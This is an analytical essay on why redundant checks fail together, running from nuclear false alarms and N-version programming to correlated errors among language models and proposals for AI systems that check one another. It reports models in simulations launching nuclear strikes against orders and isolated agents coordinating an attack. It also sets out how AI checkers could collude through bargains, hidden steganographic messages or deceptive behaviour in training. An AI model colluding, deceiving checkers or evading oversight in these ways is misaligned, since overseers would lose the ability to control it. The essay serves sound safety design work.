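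A president acting alone would satisfy a promise of human control, and the promise does not limit how much an AI system may influence that president. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to speed up commanders' decisions with AI, including in nuclear command and communications. It also cites simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The models did not control real weapons, but the results are a reason to be careful about taking language models' advice in a crisis.

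Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that an AI system that advises commanders can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. Blair estimates that a president who seemed to be under attack would have about six minutes to decide. If an AI system had prepared the warning assessment and ranked the options, the president would still make the decision, but might have little time to question the assessment or the ranking.

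## When independent checks fail together, 1979–2026

A president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a missile warning, beginning with reports from two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust soon after a launch. Ground radars detect the missiles some minutes later, once they rise above the horizon. American officers compare the two before they treat an attack as real, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Sunlight can trigger a false alarm in a heat sensor but not in a radar, so both should rarely be wrong at the same time.

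If each of two kinds of sensor falsely reported an attack in one hour out of 10,000, or about once every 14 months, and the errors were independent, both would do so in the same hour about once in 11,000 years. This estimate leaves out errors in the computers and communication lines that handle the sensors' data, where the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

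On November 9, 1979, a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, was reporting incoming Soviet missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the warning turned out to be false. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, reported in 1981 that test data had entered the live warning system. Officers could identify the error by checking the satellites and radars, which had detected no attack. A review board similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents spent four months investigating the cause (NORAD 1980).

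Three more false alarms followed within two weeks in the spring of 1980. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defense secretary to Carter, traced all three to the same component of NORAD's computer system, which combines several data streams for transmission. The May 28 alarm lasted six seconds, and staff immediately recognized it as an anomaly. The June 3 alarm lasted about half an hour. Engineers then changed the computer program to recognize the error if it recurred, but the new program did not immediately identify a similar error on June 6.

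GAO (1985) blamed a faulty chip and lax test procedures. By then NORAD had installed backup systems, but it still used incompatible computers, and its central command center did not yet have an uninterruptible power supply.

More satellites or radars would not have prevented any of these alarms, because the fault was in equipment that handled the warnings after detection. The sensors were useful because people could check them separately from the faulty equipment. Checking them takes time and people who still treat an alarm as serious. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

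### What Petrov had to go on

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command center for Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov judged the reports false. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket exhaust.

Petrov had no proof that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he doubted it mainly because the United States would have opened a war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

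At first, the empty radar screens were little evidence against an attack, because the radars would not have picked up real missiles until minutes after the satellites did. The screens became strong evidence only once missiles should have appeared on them. The four additional launch reports were weak evidence of an attack because they came from the same satellite system as the first. If something was fooling that system, it could easily produce five false reports.

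The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that many people credit Petrov with preventing a mistaken retaliation and possibly a nuclear war, which may overstate his role. Under Soviet procedure, his report would have gone to the country's leaders, who normally planned to wait for explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating. But he kept a false report from reaching them at a bad time, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

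### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers hoped to protect software the way dual phenomenology protects missile warning. Under N-version programming, proposed in the late 1970s, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong.

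*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs for a simple anti-missile system and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to examine simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. It also had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

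Twenty-seven programs passed, and Knight and Leveson ran each of them on the same million simulated cases. They compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering.

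Some of the shared failures came from mistakes that looked reasonable. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding made them differ in borderline cases. Other programmers, testing whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

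Having the programs written at two universities did little to prevent shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same error.

### The critics and what voting still achieved

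Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly because the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming casual. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed on average in 0.07% of cases, lower than any failure rate published from the UCLA experiments. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted their results had not tested for independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, run on 921,000 cases, had reached the same conclusion as theirs, and one of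 the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it.

The reply is convincing on the main point, because nobody had produced a set of programs that passed a test of independence. The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines are not professionals building an aircraft, but Knight and Leveson had already said that the result might not extend to other programs. They had also never claimed that voting was useless. On average, a majority in a group of three programs failed in about 0.004% of cases, about 17 times less often than a single program. The published failure counts imply that the rate would have been nearly 40 times lower still if the programs had failed independently.

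Safety also depends on what a system does when its programs disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever two programs gave different results. A fault in one program would stop a train, but the same fault in both could leave the signal green.

### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model, first developed for nuclear power, applies the reasoning used for a bomb's two strong links to any number of units. Each unit fails with probability q, and a share β of its failures are common-cause failures, which affect every unit at once. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a manual for reliability software, explains that the model neglects coincidences between independent failures. This section includes them to show how little they matter.

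For five Minuteman crews, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going rogue, the k-of-n formula gave a chance of about 1 in 10 million that two or more would do so together. With common causes, and ten possible pairs of crews, it becomes roughly

P = βq + 10 × [(1 − β)q]².

If one rogue attempt in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1), shared causes contribute 0.1 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Independent coincidences contribute about 1 in 12 million, which adds less than 1%. A rogue launch is therefore about 100 times more likely than it would be if all failures were independent.

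| Votes needed out of five | No common cause | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

With β at 0.1, requiring a second vote still helps a great deal, but requiring a third, fourth or fifth adds almost nothing, because an influence that moves all five crews satisfies any threshold. Once a few votes are required, a designer gains more by reducing β, for example by removing a shared message channel, than by raising the threshold.

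Nobody has published a value of β for missile crews. Plausible shared causes of failure include a forged order that every crew accepts and a rumor of war that reaches them all.

The model also assumes that a common cause strikes everyone, which is too pessimistic for large groups. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 894 of the 1,255 shared failures involved only two or three of the 27 programs, and none involved more than eight. When a common cause affects only part of a group, raising the threshold keeps helping for longer than the table shows. Nuclear plant analysts therefore mostly use models that estimate separately how often two, three or more units fail together.

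### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI systems can now write the programs cheaply, which has revived interest in N-version programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. They gave the original specification to agents from five suppliers, running 23 models, and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

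Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in programs from different suppliers and in all three languages. Among pairs of failing programs, 55% of those from different suppliers failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same supplier, so changing the supplier helped only a little.

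Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs, with the majority deciding. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this strong evidence for the method, and it is. The improvement came from two sound programs outvoting a very bad one. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but the worst group failed only 419 times. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, very close to that group maximum. Nearly all of them must have contained two programs with the same common mistake, which voting can't remove.

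*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports less favorable results from 12 models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting produced less than half the improvement expected if failures were independent, and no group did better than the best single model. Programs by the same model failed together more often than programs by different models. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, which suggests that asking one model twice in different words doesn't provide an independent second opinion.

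### Do different models make the same mistakes?

AI systems that might one day have to agree on drastic action would probably descend from today's large language models, which learn from huge collections of text. Several researchers have measured how often such models make mistakes together.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on the other, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

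Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Such cases make it hard to tell from a list of suppliers whether products are independent, because a buyer may not know that two of them share an ancestor.

The comparison with random choice probably overstates the problem somewhat. Examiners write some wrong answers to be tempting, so two people who had never met would also often pick the same one. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right answer. But the agreement still isn't harmless, since a protective AI system might also face situations where the wrong choice looks tempting.

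Similar results come from tasks without multiple-choice answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three companies, forecast 568 events. Their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, which makes these figures less certain.

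*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates. The errors of single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent estimates that would be worth as much as an average of n related ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation. For 30 answers with r = 0.59, the result is about 1.65. Even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.59, or about 1.7 independent ones. Repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of them were worth about 1.1. The formula applies to averages of estimates and not to yes-or-no votes, but it shows why a panel of copies can look much larger than it is.

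### Developers, data and capability

Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same developer are more likely to fail together. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. A shared base architecture added 8 points on the first leaderboard. But in the test of numerical estimates, models of the same family were not detectably more alike than models of different families. Using models from different developers seems worthwhile, but most of the correlation remains.

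Shared training data is a plausible cause, but researchers can't easily test it because companies rarely disclose exactly what they train on. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that all the large models learn from much of the same public internet and so absorb the same stories and assumptions. It also suggests that training models on human ratings of their answers may push them towards similar habits.

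More capable models also seem to agree more when they are wrong. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models that were each well above average in accuracy (by one standard deviation) shared a wrong answer about 13 points more often on one leaderboard and 5 points more often on the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

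similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction for chance matters because accurate models often agree just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity between models rose with capability. Harder questions explained little of the increase, and using an alternative to the usual architecture did not seem enough to avoid it.

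Two models can be more similar and still share fewer errors. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 30% of questions and wrong together on 15%, while two stronger models are each wrong on 5% and wrong together on 4%. The stronger pair's errors overlap much more, but the two fail together about a quarter as often. However, the second strong model would catch only one in five of the first one's mistakes, which makes it a much weaker safeguard than its 95% accuracy suggests.

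The similarity also affects AI systems that check each other's work. Goel and colleagues had models judge other models' answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time, and those of a Llama model from another company 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Every judge they tested gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after accounting for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this is partly because a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct when another model gives it.

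### Why pairs of models are not enough

Most of these measurements compare two models at a time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that such comparisons can't determine how often a whole group will fail together. The table illustrates this with an invented example, listing which of three models get each of four questions wrong.

| Question | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
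| 1 | All three models | Nobody |
| 2 | Model 1 | Models 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Model 2 | Models 1 and 3 |
| 4 | Model 3 | Models 2 and 3 |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one, so any statistic about single models or pairs is the same for both. But all the models in group A are wrong together on one question, which never happens in group B. Group B therefore does better if a wrong decision requires every model to be wrong, but worse if a majority decides, with three wrong decisions out of four against one for group A.

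Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the leading models of mid-2026, on 330 competition mathematics questions. All 67 models were wrong on 17 questions, or about 5%. Pairwise correlations alone would have predicted about 2%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen, who works for a company, published the result as a preprint. Still, if the models had been independent, all 67 would almost never have been wrong on the same question.

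Requiring a group to agree can block wrong answers even when its majority vote is less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4%. A system that acted only when all 15 models agreed could therefore have acted on a wrong answer at most 1.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone. It would also have failed to act whenever a single weak model missed an answer the others got right.

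These tests use questions with known answers. Nobody has a similar set of graded cases for deciding whether to shut down another country's network, so designers would have to estimate the overlap from tasks that may not resemble that decision.

The tests also measure mistakes that each system makes on its own. Knight and Leveson could tell their students not to talk to one another, and some of the students were 3,000 miles apart and had never met. AI agents may be harder to keep apart. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another during a security test coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A correlation measured while systems work separately does not predict how they will vote if they can exchange messages. Some researchers argue that advanced AI systems would have reasons to collude.

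## Proposals for AI systems that check one another

Collusion matters because several researchers hope to make powerful AI safe by dividing it among many systems that check one another. They want to avoid a future in which one system outmatches everyone else and nobody can correct it.

### One guardian with nothing outside it

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) named this kind of future a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. *Singleton*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, gives as examples an AI with general abilities that has rapidly made itself far more intelligent and a world government armed with mind control and mass surveillance. A singleton might allow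 much variety beneath it, or it might wipe out civilization as it took power.

A protective AI system could come close to being a singleton. To stop anyone in the world from building a dangerous AI, it would have to find every such project and overpower whoever ran it, even a government. A lone guardian has some appeal because rivals could not deadlock it or draw it into an arms race. But if its builders gave it slightly wrong values, or it reasoned badly about what counts as a catastrophe, it might treat people who tried to correct it as an internal threat.

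Like a singleton, the US president decides alone whether to use nuclear weapons. But the president has to leave office and does not control voters or other nuclear states, while a singleton is by definition too strong for anything outside it to overrule.

Bostrom defines a singleton by the number of decision-makers, not machines, so twenty AI systems that always acted together would be a singleton. Having several systems therefore helps only if some would sometimes refuse to go along with the others.

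### Many specialized systems

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that researchers had too often pictured advanced AI as a single rational mind pursuing goals. He restated his alternative in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which divides a large task among people and separate AI systems:

- AI models compete to propose plans and to criticize them.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems.
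- Specialized agents carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
- Other AI systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

This is roughly how large organizations already work. Drexler thinks such a system could have abilities far beyond those of people without any one part being a superintelligent agent, and that people would not have to trust any single part, provided the parts did not conspire. He says the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990, but he delayed.

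Drexler's case against collusion rests on six conditions that a designer can influence.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | How a designer might arrange this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Ask several different systems for competing answers |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins it | Use several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
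| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and some of their goals conflict | Give proposers and critics opposing objectives |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows through a few narrow channels | Connect only the parts that need to be connected |
| They decide repeatedly and can watch one another | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others | Use fixed models that keep no memory between problems |
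| All of them know these circumstances | They lack knowledge that a plot would require | Train each system only on what its task needs |

Nuclear forces have used some of the same methods. Minuteman crews sit in separate launch centers, some early permissive action links (PALs) let the code be split in half between two people, and the two officers who launched a Thor missile answered to different governments. Minuteman does worse on the second condition, because two crews that agree to launch don't have to persuade the other three.

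Drexler's conclusion that collusion "can readily be avoided" is too strong. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The sixth is awkward for a checker, which may need to know a great deal about the world to judge whether a drastic step is justified. His argument is also mainly about question-answering systems. A protective AI system could act directly, so colluding systems would not have to fool the people choosing a plan.

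### A bargain between two AI systems

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, rejects the idea of using AI systems to check one another. He argues that people can't take part in agreements between superintelligences, partly because people can't reason reliably about the systems' code. He expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and not with humanity. Setting them against each other, he argues, would stop working once they could reason about each other's code.

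His example has two AI systems that have made no prior agreement. One designs a nanosystem, a set of molecular-scale machines, and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The other checks the design and secretly wants paperclips. The bargain takes three steps:

1. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to whatever agent checks its designs, if the designs get through.
2. The checker examines the designer and verifies that the commitment is binding.
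3. The checker approves a dangerous design.

The designer does not need to know that the checker's goal is to make paperclips. Yudkowsky also gives a simpler version, in which the designer hides code for a new superintelligence inside the nanosystem. A superhuman checker can tell that this new system would divide the universe between the designer and the checker, but the human overseers see only an approved design.

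The simpler version exposes a gap in Drexler's fourth condition. Even if every other link between two systems is cut, the checker still has to read the other's proposal, which can contain an offer. However, Yudkowsky's example has only one checker. With several, the system making the proposal would need all of them to accept, and any that refused could tell the people in charge.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), first questioning the timing. He expects early advanced systems to be so messy that they cannot read each other's code, so they would have to learn about each other by watching behavior, much as people do. If he is right, the checker could not complete the second step and would have only an unenforceable promise from a system known to be deceptive.

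Christiano also objects that checks don't have to depend on what AI systems want. Developers can train many systems and keep searching until they find one that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires both that AI systems will cooperate against people and that this kind of training can't produce a working check. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky switches between these claims without establishing both.

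This reply works best where someone can tell afterwards whether an objection was correct. A developer can give a critic thousands of faulty programs and reward it for finding the faults, but nobody has thousands of graded cases of whether a country was about to release a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky also argues that a system aware of its situation can choose its visible behavior to deceive, so a critic might object reliably in training and stay silent in the one case that mattered. Christiano counters more generally that in almost every field of research it is much easier to verify a solution than to find one. This seems right for an engineering design, but it is less clear for a decision to disable someone else's computers, where the other side may be keeping the facts secret.

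*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) takes a position between the two. It expects AI systems to adopt something close to a shared goal eventually, but only after an unpredictable delay, partly because developers will probably not favor the skills this requires. During that delay, people might have enough bargaining power to get some of their own values included, though the post expresses considerable nervousness about this. It also rejects a suggestion by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies future technology, that AI systems united behind one goal would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning. Such systems could still contain competing models of the world and competing strategies, so people can't count on them to be incompetent.

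### When joining a conspiracy pays

The hope of dividing AI systems against each other rests partly on their having different goals. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, a forum post, explains the reasoning before arguing against it. If several systems don't share humanity's goals, they probably don't share one another's either, so people might be able to reward each of them for betraying the rest. But different goals also give AI systems something to bargain over, and Yudkowsky's staple-maker and paperclip-maker both gain from a deal. Whether AI systems bargain depends on what each expects to gain and how likely another is to report it.

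Suppose that, compared with behaving well, a system gains G if a conspiracy succeeds and loses L if someone reports it. If the chance of success is s, joining pays when

s × G > (1 − s) × L, or equivalently s > L / (G + L).

Suppose also that the conspiracy succeeds if no other system reports it, and that each has a 10% probability of reporting it. The middle column below assumes that the systems decide independently. The last column assumes that they are copies of one model and all make the same decision.

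| Other systems that must keep quiet | Chance of success, independent systems | Chance of success, copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 90% |

If a system would gain ten times as much from a successful conspiracy as it would lose from exposure, joining is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Deterring a conspirator would therefore take 23 independent systems, and no number of copies of the same system would be enough. Drexler is right that numbers and diversity help, but adding systems helps only if they actually differ from one another.

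The number of systems needed also depends on the size of the prize. If success were worth 1,000 times the loss, it would take 66 independent systems to deter a conspiracy. Having more conspirators shrinks each one's share, but even a twentieth of the universe would be a strong incentive. Making each system more willing to report helps about as much as adding systems. If each had a 20% chance of reporting, 31 systems would be enough.

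All this assumes that the systems care about a future reward. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists "AI checks and balances", in which some AI systems critique, supervise or even rewrite others, and, as a separate hope, making AI "myopic", or focused on short-run goals. The two ideas might work well together, because a checker that cared only about judging the case in front of it would not want half the universe later. The protective AI system would be harder to build this way, since its job is to prevent future catastrophes.

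The calculation also assumes that reporting works, which requires someone to believe the report. A system could falsely accuse a rival, and if the people who receive reports can't tell true ones from false ones, the threat of exposure deters much less.

### Checks that depend on understanding

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines a question closely related to how well people could judge such reports. He asks whether a superintelligent system could hold a limited public office, such as monitoring threats to humanity's survival, while people kept the power to suspend or replace it. His central claim is that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that the people in charge and the people they govern think in roughly similar ways.

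Rost illustrates the point with central banks, which are accountable in three ways: they publish information about their decisions, their leaders answer questions from legislators, and politicians can replace those leaders. These checks can work separately, so a bank that explains itself badly may still face tough questioning. With an AI system far more capable than its overseers, all three would weaken together in a common-cause failure, because each depends on the overseers being able to judge the system's performance.

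The two-person rule also requires the second person to know the task well enough to recognize a wrong act. Someone supervising a much more capable AI could meet that requirement for simple acts, such as opening a network connection, but fail it for a complicated plan.

Rost also describes how the system's limited powers could grow. Legislatures might keep giving it new tasks because it had done well on earlier ones. It might exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. The limits of its mandate would also be hard to define because complex problems overlap. Civilian custody of American nuclear weapons eroded in much the same way in the 1950s.

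Rost's argument is theoretical, and some of it may depend on the state of technology. He distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. Better tools for inspecting an AI system's internal workings might solve the first problem, and he concedes that this would soften his conclusion considerably. He runs an organization that studies how to govern advanced AI, so he has a professional stake in the question.

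He analyzes a single system and assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He notes that the analysis would change if several systems with different goals each checked the others, and he counts the danger of a single point of failure among the problems that better design might fix. He suggests that any viable proposal would probably need such mutual checks.

But adding AI checkers would not remove the need for people to understand what is happening. Suppose one system proposes shutting down a foreign computer center, a second warns that the evidence is fabricated, and a third supports the first. People who can't follow the argument can only count votes or rely on each system's past record. Because the systems would be comparable to one another, they might check each other well, but that protects people only if enough of them are acting on people's behalf. Otherwise the result is the one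 Yudkowsky describes, in which twenty superintelligences balance power among themselves and nobody represents humanity.

Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by results. Prevention fits this limit unusually badly, because if a protective AI system shuts down a computer center and no catastrophe follows, people may never learn whether one would have happened.

### Preventing collusion without preventing cooperation

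*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways groups of AI systems can fail into three kinds: miscoordination, where systems with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where systems with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where systems cooperate when people want them to compete or check each other.

Two protective AI systems might respond to the same cyberattack, with one cutting off a network that the other needs to send a repair. Two rival governments might also each run a protective system that serves its owner faithfully. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning AI systems with their own operators does not prevent conflict if the operators' interests diverge. A rule requiring both systems to agree would then work as a dual key between adversaries, whereas Britain and the United States were allies when they shared control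 of Thor missiles.

Measures that prevent collusion can cause miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues list private information as one of seven factors that raise the risk of failure, yet two of Drexler's six conditions restrict what the systems know or can tell one another. Suppose five systems must agree before any of them acts, and only one has seen proof of an attack. If it can't show the others, they will probably refuse. The restriction that helps stop the five systems from colluding also makes it harder for them to act together when they should, which is another form of the always/never dilemma.

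One compromise would be to let the systems exchange evidence only through a channel that people can read. This would take time, and it might not be fully secure, because AI systems could hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Hammond and colleagues treat this practice, called steganography, as one of the main forms of collusion. They recommend studying how to detect collusion and how it would affect safety schemes that depend on AI systems opposing each other.

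The report also warns that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Many proposals for safer AI, including Drexler's from 2019, implicitly rely on several systems. Testing each member of a panel alone would reveal little about how the panel behaves, as the attack on Hugging Face by supposedly isolated agents in July 2026 showed. The report catalogs possible failures, with examples and experiments, but does not establish how likely advanced AI systems are to collude.

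### From critics to joint approval

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* proposes something close to joint approval, but the AI systems get no vote. Critics can point out faults in a plan and monitors can report problems, but people decide. The design resembles a PAL more than a launch vote, because the decision comes from outside the machines. This makes it slower, and a protective AI system facing a fast cyberattack might have to wait hours while people weighed competing advice.

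Rost calls for AI systems that check each other but does not say how many would have to agree, what should happen if they did not, or who would choose and replace them. Who chooses and replaces them matters as much as how many must agree, since two officials who owe their jobs to the same president may not be independent.

Nuclear command plays no part in either writer's argument. Drexler's main model is the ordinary human organization. He uses his one nuclear example to warn about the unintended effects of false claims. In it, campaigners are said to have exaggerated the dangers of radiation to oppose nuclear weapons. Rost's precedents include central banks, the European Commission and the Roman dictator, an official with emergency powers for up to six months. Hammond and colleagues suggest learning from the regulation of financial markets. Yudkowsky uses imagined agents to argue against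 having AI systems check each other, and Christiano bases his reply on how developers train models.

These proposals would have benefited from nuclear history, which contains many checks that failed without any conspiracy. At Minot, for example, all four groups of checkers trusted the same paperwork. A panel of AI systems could fail in the same way without colluding, if each relied on the same evidence or assumed that the others had checked it. Drexler's conditions would help somewhat, because systems with different histories are less likely to trust the same bad source. But his second condition, that a single defector can ruin a plot, gives no protection when every system is honestly mistaken.

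## Designing an agreement rule for protective AI systems

Suppose a government gives five protective AI systems the power to shut down a laboratory's computers and lock its equipment if they conclude that the laboratory is about to release a dangerous pathogen. The five must vote before any of them acts. A wrongful shutdown would ruin legitimate research and could start a conflict if the laboratory belonged to another country, but failing to stop a release could kill a great many people.

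Nobody has built such a panel, so the error rates here are invented. If the laboratory is harmless, each system votes to disable it with probability 0.01. If the laboratory is about to release a pathogen, each system fails to vote for action with probability 0.1.

Researchers have studied agreement among AI models for chatbots and self-driving cars. They have also studied locks for data centers and chips. Applying their results to a panel with this much power is inference, as is any comparison with nuclear weapons.

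### How many votes to require

The k-of-n formula for Minuteman crews also gives the risks for this panel. The third column of the table adds a common cause, using the beta-factor model. The model assumes that one-tenth of each system's wrong votes to act come from something that misleads all five at once, such as a forged report on the laboratory's purchases.

| Votes needed out of five | Wrongful action, independent errors | Wrongful action, one-tenth of errors shared | Missed action, independent errors |
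| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 560 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 41% |

If errors are independent, each extra vote required makes a wrongful action at least 100 times rarer. If some errors share a cause, the risk can't fall below 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, at any threshold. Raising the threshold from three votes to five then removes less than 1% of wrongful actions, but increases the share of real emergencies the panel misses from 0.9% to 41%.

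If the panel examined 100 harmless laboratories a year, a three-vote rule would lead to about one wrongful shutdown every ten years, compared with about one every thousand years if errors were independent. The assumed one-tenth share of common errors may also be too low, given how often today's language models make the same mistakes. If the share were one-half, the panel would wrongly disable at least one in every 200 harmless laboratories it examined. Giving the five systems separately gathered evidence would help much more than requiring a fourth vote.

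Missed votes can have shared causes too, since a laboratory that hides its work well may deceive every system. If one-tenth of missed votes have such a cause, the panel misses at least 1% of emergencies at any threshold, and 1.6% with a three-vote rule.

The choice between two votes and three depends on how much worse a missed release is than a wrongful shutdown, and on what share of the suspected laboratories are guilty. With the table's risks for shared errors and one guilty laboratory in 100, a two-vote rule does less harm than a three-vote rule only if a missed release is more than about ten times as bad as a wrongful shutdown. A pandemic would surely be more than ten times as bad, so these figures favor two votes. Four votes would do less harm than three only if a wrongful shutdown were about 100 times as bad as a missed release.

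The best reason to require a third vote is that some of the systems may be hostile. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) sets out three requirements for a group of models that answers questions jointly. Safety, which resembles negative control, means the group should rarely give a dangerous answer. Liveness, which resembles positive control, means it should always remain able to give a usable answer eventually. Anti-collusion means the group must withstand any behavior by a minority of its members.

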